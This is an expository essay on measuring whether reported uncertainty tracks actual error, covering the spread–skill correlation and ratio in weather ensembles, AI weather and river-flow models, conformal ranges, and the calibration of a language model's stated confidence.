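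Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty handle mixed difficulty by assuming more about how people form their confidence. They come from models that can include several levels of difficulty at once and still give each person a single score, but that score is only as good as the model's assumptions. In Rahnev's data, the two measures had almost no correlation with each other across people, so they are unlikely to both be good measures of the same ability.

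*Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) describes a score called meta-I, which needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. It measures, in bits, how much knowing a person's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether their answer is right. (One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.) With 75% of answers right, the uncertainty starts at 0.81 bits. In the extreme mixture of blank and clear pictures, a low rating leaves one bit of uncertainty and a high rating leaves none. The average is 0.5 bits, so confidence provides 0.31 bits of information. A perfect judge who got 75% right at a single level of difficulty, with normal noise, would provide only 0.08. Even without an assumption about the shape of the noise, then, the score is almost four times as high for the mixture, though the person only has to notice which pictures are blank.

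## What does the correlation show about forecasts and AI models?

For a weather ensemble, the reported uncertainty is the spread of its runs. Forecasters call the correlation between this spread and the forecast's error the spread–skill correlation. According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Spread skill correlation*, it may be rather low even for a perfect model. Grimit and Mass cite more than a dozen studies of forecasts, from cyclone tracks to thunderstorm rain, in which the correlation generally didn't exceed 0.6 to 0.7.

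### Four correlations and an objection

In 2004, Jewson, in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, listed four common versions of the correlation. If e is the error and s is the standard deviation of the runs, they are the correlations between

1. |e| and s,
2. e² and s,
3. |e| and s²,
4. e² and s².

The last one is ρ. Jewson's first concern was calibration. Forecasters correct raw spread with an offset and a multiplier, which they can apply to either the standard deviation or the variance. Offsets and multipliers don't change a correlation, so calibrating the standard deviation leaves the first two versions the same, and calibrating the variance leaves the last two the same. Jewson recommends choosing the version that matches whichever calibration fits the data better.

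The objection concerns the offset, the constant added when the variance is calibrated. Suppose the variance among the runs is 1 on half of the days and 9 on the other half. If the calibrated variance is 45.5 plus half of that, it is 46 or 50. The spread is larger on exactly the harder days, but a forecaster who reported a variance of 48 every day would do almost as well. Jewson argues that in such cases the correlation may be large even though the forecaster would lose nothing by ignoring the spread.

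The spread is nearly useless here, but the correlation isn't large. The calibrated variances have a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 2, so ω is 0.042 and the correlation can be at most 0.03 if the errors are normal.

This holds much more generally. If you fit a straight line to squared error against raw variance, the fitted values are the calibrated variances, and their standard deviation is ρ times that of the squared errors. Since the squared errors have a variance of (K − 1)m²,

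standard deviation of calibrated variance / its mean = ρ√(K − 1).

With normal errors, K is at least 3, so a correlation of 0.3 means the calibrated variance varies by at least 42% of its mean, and the margin varies by about half that. Jewson found that the calibrated errors at Heathrow were very close to normal, so a high correlation there would have been good evidence that the uncertainty really varied.

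### Where the objection survives

A correlation can be high with little variation in difficulty if K is close to 1, which means that the errors are nearly always the same size. That is rare for a single place, but forecasters often average the squared errors over many places before they calculate the correlation, and this has a similar effect. If N places share the same v each day and have independent normal errors, the ceiling is

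ρ = 1 / √(1 + (2/N)(1 + 1/ω²)).

Take an ω² of 0.01, where the margin varies by only about 5% from day to day. The ceiling is 0.07 for one place and 0.91 for the average of 1,000 places. With so many places, the correlation is large and the varying spread is still almost worthless to someone who lives in one of them, just as Jewson argued. (Errors in neighbouring places are related, so the number of independent places is much smaller than the number of points on a weather map.)

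Averaging over days does the same. Hopson and colleagues suggested sorting forecasts into groups by spread, averaging the errors in each group and correlating the averages. A perfect ensemble then scores close to 1 at every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). This removes the low ceiling but hides how much the difficulty varies. The results for their rainfall data were also largely inconclusive, because the range of plausible scores for the real forecasts overlapped with the ranges for both a perfect ensemble and one with no skill.

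More often, the correlation is real but too small to be useful. As an alternative, Jewson proposed the coefficient of variation of spread, which is the standard deviation of the calibrated spread divided by its mean. The two measures are closely related. When the coefficient is small, ω is about twice as large, because squaring a margin doubles its relative variation. The correlation's ceiling for normal errors is therefore about 1.4 times the coefficient. At Heathrow, the coefficient was little more than 10%, which gives the ceiling of about 0.14.

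The coefficient must be calculated from the calibrated spread, since raw spread can vary a lot for no good reason. Hopson and colleagues use a similar quantity, the squared mean of the spread divided by the mean of its square. If the spread is a variance, this ratio equals 1/(1 + ω²), so it approaches 1 as the spread varies less. At longer lead times, their rainfall forecasts came closer to the ceiling, which means the spread was more trustworthy, but the ratio also moved towards 1, which means the spread was less informative.

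### What a small variation is worth

When ω² is small and the reports are perfect, the varying uncertainty adds about ω²/4 nats per forecast to the logarithmic score. With an ω² of 0.04, that is 0.01 nats a day. Jewson tested the Heathrow forecasts on half a year at a time, so even a perfect ensemble with this little variation would have gained only about 1.8 nats, and chance alone would have moved that total by about 1.9. Such an ensemble would have shown a statistically significant gain only about one time in six, so Jewson's finding of no benefit is poor evidence that the spread was wrong, though it is good evidence that the spread wasn't much use at Heathrow.

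The gain is modest even when the spread varies a lot. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-run ensemble whose spread varied about as much as in the most variable real ensembles. They scored predictions of the error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast distribution with what happened. Predicting the error from each day's spread improved the score by 6% over using the same error distribution every day.

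The wrong scale can do far more damage than this. At lead times of one and two days, Jewson found that the Heathrow spread was much too small. Forecasts that used it without calibration scored worse than simply giving the usual range of temperatures for the time of year, even though the spread did correlate with the errors. A later summary of this research, *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, reports no more than a tiny benefit from ensemble spread. Letting the calibration change with the season, by contrast, was "extremely beneficial", and nobody needs an ensemble to know the season. (The seasonal version also corrected the temperature estimates, so the benefit didn't come only from better uncertainties.)

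Jewson also found that the spread varied little compared with the forecast temperature, and took this as part of the reason the spread added so little. That explanation is doubtful. If the forecast temperature varied twice as much from day to day and the uncertainties stayed the same, knowing those uncertainties would improve the logarithmic score just as much.

### A ratio of averages

Developers of AI weather models often report the spread–skill ratio instead of the correlation. They average the variance among the runs over many forecasts, take the square root, and divide it by the root mean squared error of the ensemble's average. A ratio below 1 means that the spread is too small on average. (The ideal ratio is slightly below 1 without a correction for the number of runs, but with 50 runs the difference is only 1%.)

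The ratio measures the level of reported uncertainty, which doesn't affect the correlation, but not the trial-by-trial agreement with error that the correlation measures. The table shows four large ensembles that make the same forecasts, with a true variance of 1 on half the days and 4 on the other half. The last column gives the logarithmic score lost per forecast compared with reporting the correct variances.

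| Variance reported on easy and hard days | Ratio | ρ | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 | undefined | 0.11 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The third ensemble has a perfect ratio of 1, even though it is most confident on the days when its errors are largest. Spaeth and Roberts call agreement between the averages marginal reliability, and note that it isn't enough for people who have to act on individual forecasts. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025), which tests neural networks that simulate physical systems, also describes a ratio of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for a perfect forecast.

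Recent AI models do well on the ratio. In *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, Choi and Hong (2026) report that the ratio for Astra, a weather model from Seoul National University, rises from 0.90 one day ahead to 1.00 at 15 days, averaged over eight variables. From day 9, Astra's ratio is closer to 1 than those of the European Centre's conventional ensemble and GenCast, an earlier AI model.

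An ensemble can have a ratio of 1 at 15 days without carrying any information about the current situation. For example, an ensemble made of the weather on the same date in 50 past years would have a ratio of about 1 at every lead time. The real weather would look like just another member, so the spread would be the right size on average.

Astra's other scores say more about its accuracy than about its knowledge of when it errs. Compared with the European Centre's ensemble, its root mean squared error is 6.1% lower and its CRPS is 7.1% lower. If every error shrank by 6.1%, and the reported margins shrank to match, the CRPS of normal forecasts would also fall by 6.1%. Most of the improvement in CRPS could therefore come from better estimates. (The comparison is rough, because the CRPS average includes humidity and the other one doesn't.)

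### When spread and error agree by accident

The ratio can also be perfect when the forecasts have a serious fault, as Dirkson and Buehner show with a simulated ensemble. The simulated quantity could be temperature, in degrees above or below normal for the time of year. The true temperature has a variance of 1, but each run has a variance of 4, so the runs vary twice as far from normal as the real temperature does. Any two runs have a covariance of 3.3, and each run has a covariance of 1.8 with the truth.

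On a typical day the runs differ only by the part of their variance that they don't share, which is 4 − 3.3 = 0.7. With many runs, the mean squared error of their average is

1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7.

Spread and error are equal, so their ratio is 1. The forecasts also pass another standard test, the rank histogram, in which forecasters sort the runs from coldest to warmest and count how often the true temperature falls in each position. It fell in each position about equally often.

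But if the runs average 3.6 degrees above normal, the true temperature will average only about 2.0 above normal, nearly two standard deviations below the ensemble mean. When the runs average zero degrees above normal, the true temperature is usually within 0.15 degrees of their average, although their spread is 0.84. The expected squared error is 2.7 on the first day and 0.02 on the second, but the expected spread is the same on both. Over many days, the correlation between squared error and spread would be zero.

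Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the errors from the size of the forecast, but correcting them would be better. Multiplying every ensemble average by 0.54 would cut the mean squared error from 0.7 to about 0.02. The agreement between spread and error does not show that this correction is possible.

Dirkson and Buehner give a second example, in which the usual diagnosis makes things worse. The runs again have twice the standard deviation of the truth, but the average variance among them is 0.4 and the mean squared error is 1.0. A forecasting centre would normally conclude that the spread is too small and add random noise to the runs, which makes both figures 1.0. Halving every run's departure from normal would instead make both 0.1. Both remedies produce a ratio of 1, but adding noise leaves ten times as much squared error.

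Dirkson and Buehner found signs of the same fault in real forecasts. In Canada's 20-run ensemble, forecast temperatures five days ahead varied too much over the southeastern United States during two months of summer. After they removed the average bias, spread and error agreed there and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still gave unusually high temperatures too large a probability. They recommend checking separately whether the runs have the right average, vary as much as the real weather, and correlate with the truth as strongly as with one another.

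Their result weakens a common argument for AI models. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) interpret ratios near 1 as a sign that the real weather is interchangeable with their model's runs, and cite rank histograms as confirmation. The faulty simulated ensemble passes both tests, so they wouldn't reveal the same fault in FourCastNet 3 if the model had it.

### Ranges that miss too often

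Another way to check reported uncertainty is to measure how often the truth falls inside a stated range. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, tested GenCast and two other leading models, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, on temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. In most cases, the models' 90% ranges contained the truth less than 90% of the time. They contained it even less often on extreme days, when the temperature or rainfall was above the 95th percentile for that place and date.

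The result for extreme days partly results from how Asch and colleagues chose them. Suppose a forecaster knows only the local climate and always gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This range contains the true value on 90% of all days but on none of the extreme ones, even though the forecaster has made the best possible use of very little information. Better forecasts would lose less coverage on extreme days, but even perfect ones would usually lose some. The shortfall over all days is better evidence of overconfidence.

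Asch and colleagues correct the ranges by widening them after each miss and narrowing them after each success. For a 90% range, a miss widens the next ranges nine times as much as a success narrows them, so the width settles when one forecast in ten misses. Overall coverage typically came within one percentage point of the target within days. But the method could achieve the same coverage for a forecaster who gave nearly the same range every day, because coverage is also an average and can be right even if the ranges don't show which days are hard to forecast.

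A forecaster can also know that a day is hard to predict without knowing where the errors will be. In Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026), *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*, a generative AI model and a conventional method each produced an ensemble of very short-term rain forecasts for Belgium. The spread of each ensemble gave an estimate of the error at almost all spatial scales, and both ensembles adapted to the type of rain, such as showers or steady rain. But both had little ability to show where on the map the error would occur. Similarly, the length estimator might be able to tell that today's estimates would be poor, but not which objects she would misjudge.

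### Correlations from neural networks

Some researchers report the correlation for neural networks. Scher and Messori (2020), in *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, tested four ways of turning a network that made single forecasts into an ensemble: adding random noise to the starting weather, adding disturbances chosen to grow quickly, switching off random parts of the network, and retraining it from different random starts. The correlation between spread and error was roughly 0.45 to 0.65. A conventional ensemble had similar correlations, although its errors were much smaller.

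Scher and Messori note that even a perfect ensemble wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, but they compare their correlations with zero and with the conventional ensemble, not with the maximum a perfect ensemble could reach. The limits for single errors, 0.577 for squared errors and 0.798 for absolute ones, don't apply here because Scher and Messori averaged both spread and error over the Northern Hemisphere before correlating them, and the maximum for those averages could be much higher. Their test also covered two whole years, so if errors are larger in some seasons, that may account for part of the correlation.

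Choosing each ensemble's settings for the highest correlation instead of the smallest error made the random noise, the growing disturbances and the share of the network switched off all ten times as large. The correlation improved at most lead times for the two methods that disturb the starting weather, but the forecasts got worse. A developer who optimized for the correlation could therefore end up with a model that makes larger errors but predicts them slightly better.

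At longer lead times, the correlation was fairly high with only two runs, fell as Scher and Messori added more, and then rose again. They suspect that tiny ensembles make large errors that the spread of their runs predicts well. Lengyel and colleagues' formula for people who draw samples gives a similar dip when the errors have heavy tails, for much the same reason.

### Good ranking, bad margins

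Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten copies of a neural network to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The copies differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They used the average of the ten predictions as the forecast and the variance among them as the reported uncertainty.

To test the ranking, Gallant and Wilson removed the forecasts with the largest spread first and tracked how quickly the typical error of the rest fell. They then compared this with removing the forecasts with the largest actual errors first. The gap between the two curves was 0.071, where 0 means a perfect ranking. That gap is small for a comparison with the actual errors, which even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of its own uncertainty could not rank exactly.

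The forecasts' margins of error were too narrow. Typical errors were about twice as large as the spread implied at ordinary flows, and 4.3 times as large in the top tenth of predicted flows. On the 603 occasions when a river rose above its highest level in the training data, the factor was 18. These last cases were selected by observed flow, which tends to exaggerate the problem for the same reason as with extreme weather. Gallant and Wilson therefore repeated the main analysis with predicted flow, which gave the factor of 4.3.

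Some of the shortfall is expected. Ten networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, and their disagreement can't reflect those shared mistakes or errors in the river measurements. A single multiplier wouldn't fix the margins, because the errors grow faster than the spread. In the fitted relationship, when the spread is ten times larger, the error is about 20 times larger.

The ranking is also less impressive than it seems, because Gallant and Wilson did almost as well when they ranked the forecasts by predicted flow instead of spread. Large flows have large errors, so predicted flow, which anyone can read from the forecast, is a difficulty cue. The cue is so strong here because flows differ enormously between rivers and between days. As the range of difficulty widens, rankings based on a good cue can come close to perfect. The rainfall rule that Hopson and colleagues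 tested relied on the same kind of cue.

A simulated ceiling, like the one Rasmussen and colleagues used for chemical predictions, would show how much of the remaining gap is due to chance. But it wouldn't separate the spread from the cue. That would require comparing days with the same predicted flow, much as Koblinger compared trials with the same contrast and display time.

### Asking a language model for its margins

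Language models can state estimates and margins in words, so a researcher could calculate ρ for them as for the length estimator. The same cue, the size of the quantity, would affect the result. Suppose a model estimates the populations of many towns and attaches a margin of 20% to every estimate, and its errors are in fact normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%. The populations follow a log-normal distribution, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The squared margins then vary enormously, with an ω² of about 54, and the long-run correlation is 0.574.

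That is almost the highest correlation possible with normal errors, and the model gets it by multiplying each estimate by 0.2. Its training data may include one town's census figures a thousand times and another's never, but both towns get a 20% margin. Dividing each error and margin by the estimate removes the cue. Every margin is then 20%, so the correlation is undefined.

With right-or-wrong questions, the corresponding cue is how hard a question is for everyone. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, with equal numbers of each. If it reports 90% confidence on every easy question and 50% on every hard one, its confidence has a correlation of 0.44 with whether its answers are right. This correlation need not reflect self-knowledge, because the same confidence would predict another model's answers equally well if that model had the same accuracy on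 each kind of question.

Now suppose the model can also divide the hard questions into two equal groups, one where it is right 80% of the time and one where it is right 20%. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but it can now report a different confidence for each group. The table compares the two cases, assuming the other model is equally accurate on both groups.

| What the confidence follows | Correlation with its own answers | Correlation with the other model's answers |
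|---|---|---|
| Only whether the question is hard | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Also which of its hard answers are likely to be right | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The difference between the columns is more informative than either correlation alone. If a model's confidence predicts its own mistakes no better than it predicts another model's, there is no evidence that the confidence reflects anything beyond how hard the questions are. But the test can miss self-knowledge. Two models that learned from much the same text may lack the same facts, and each one's confidence would then predict the other's mistakes even if it came from monitoring its own.
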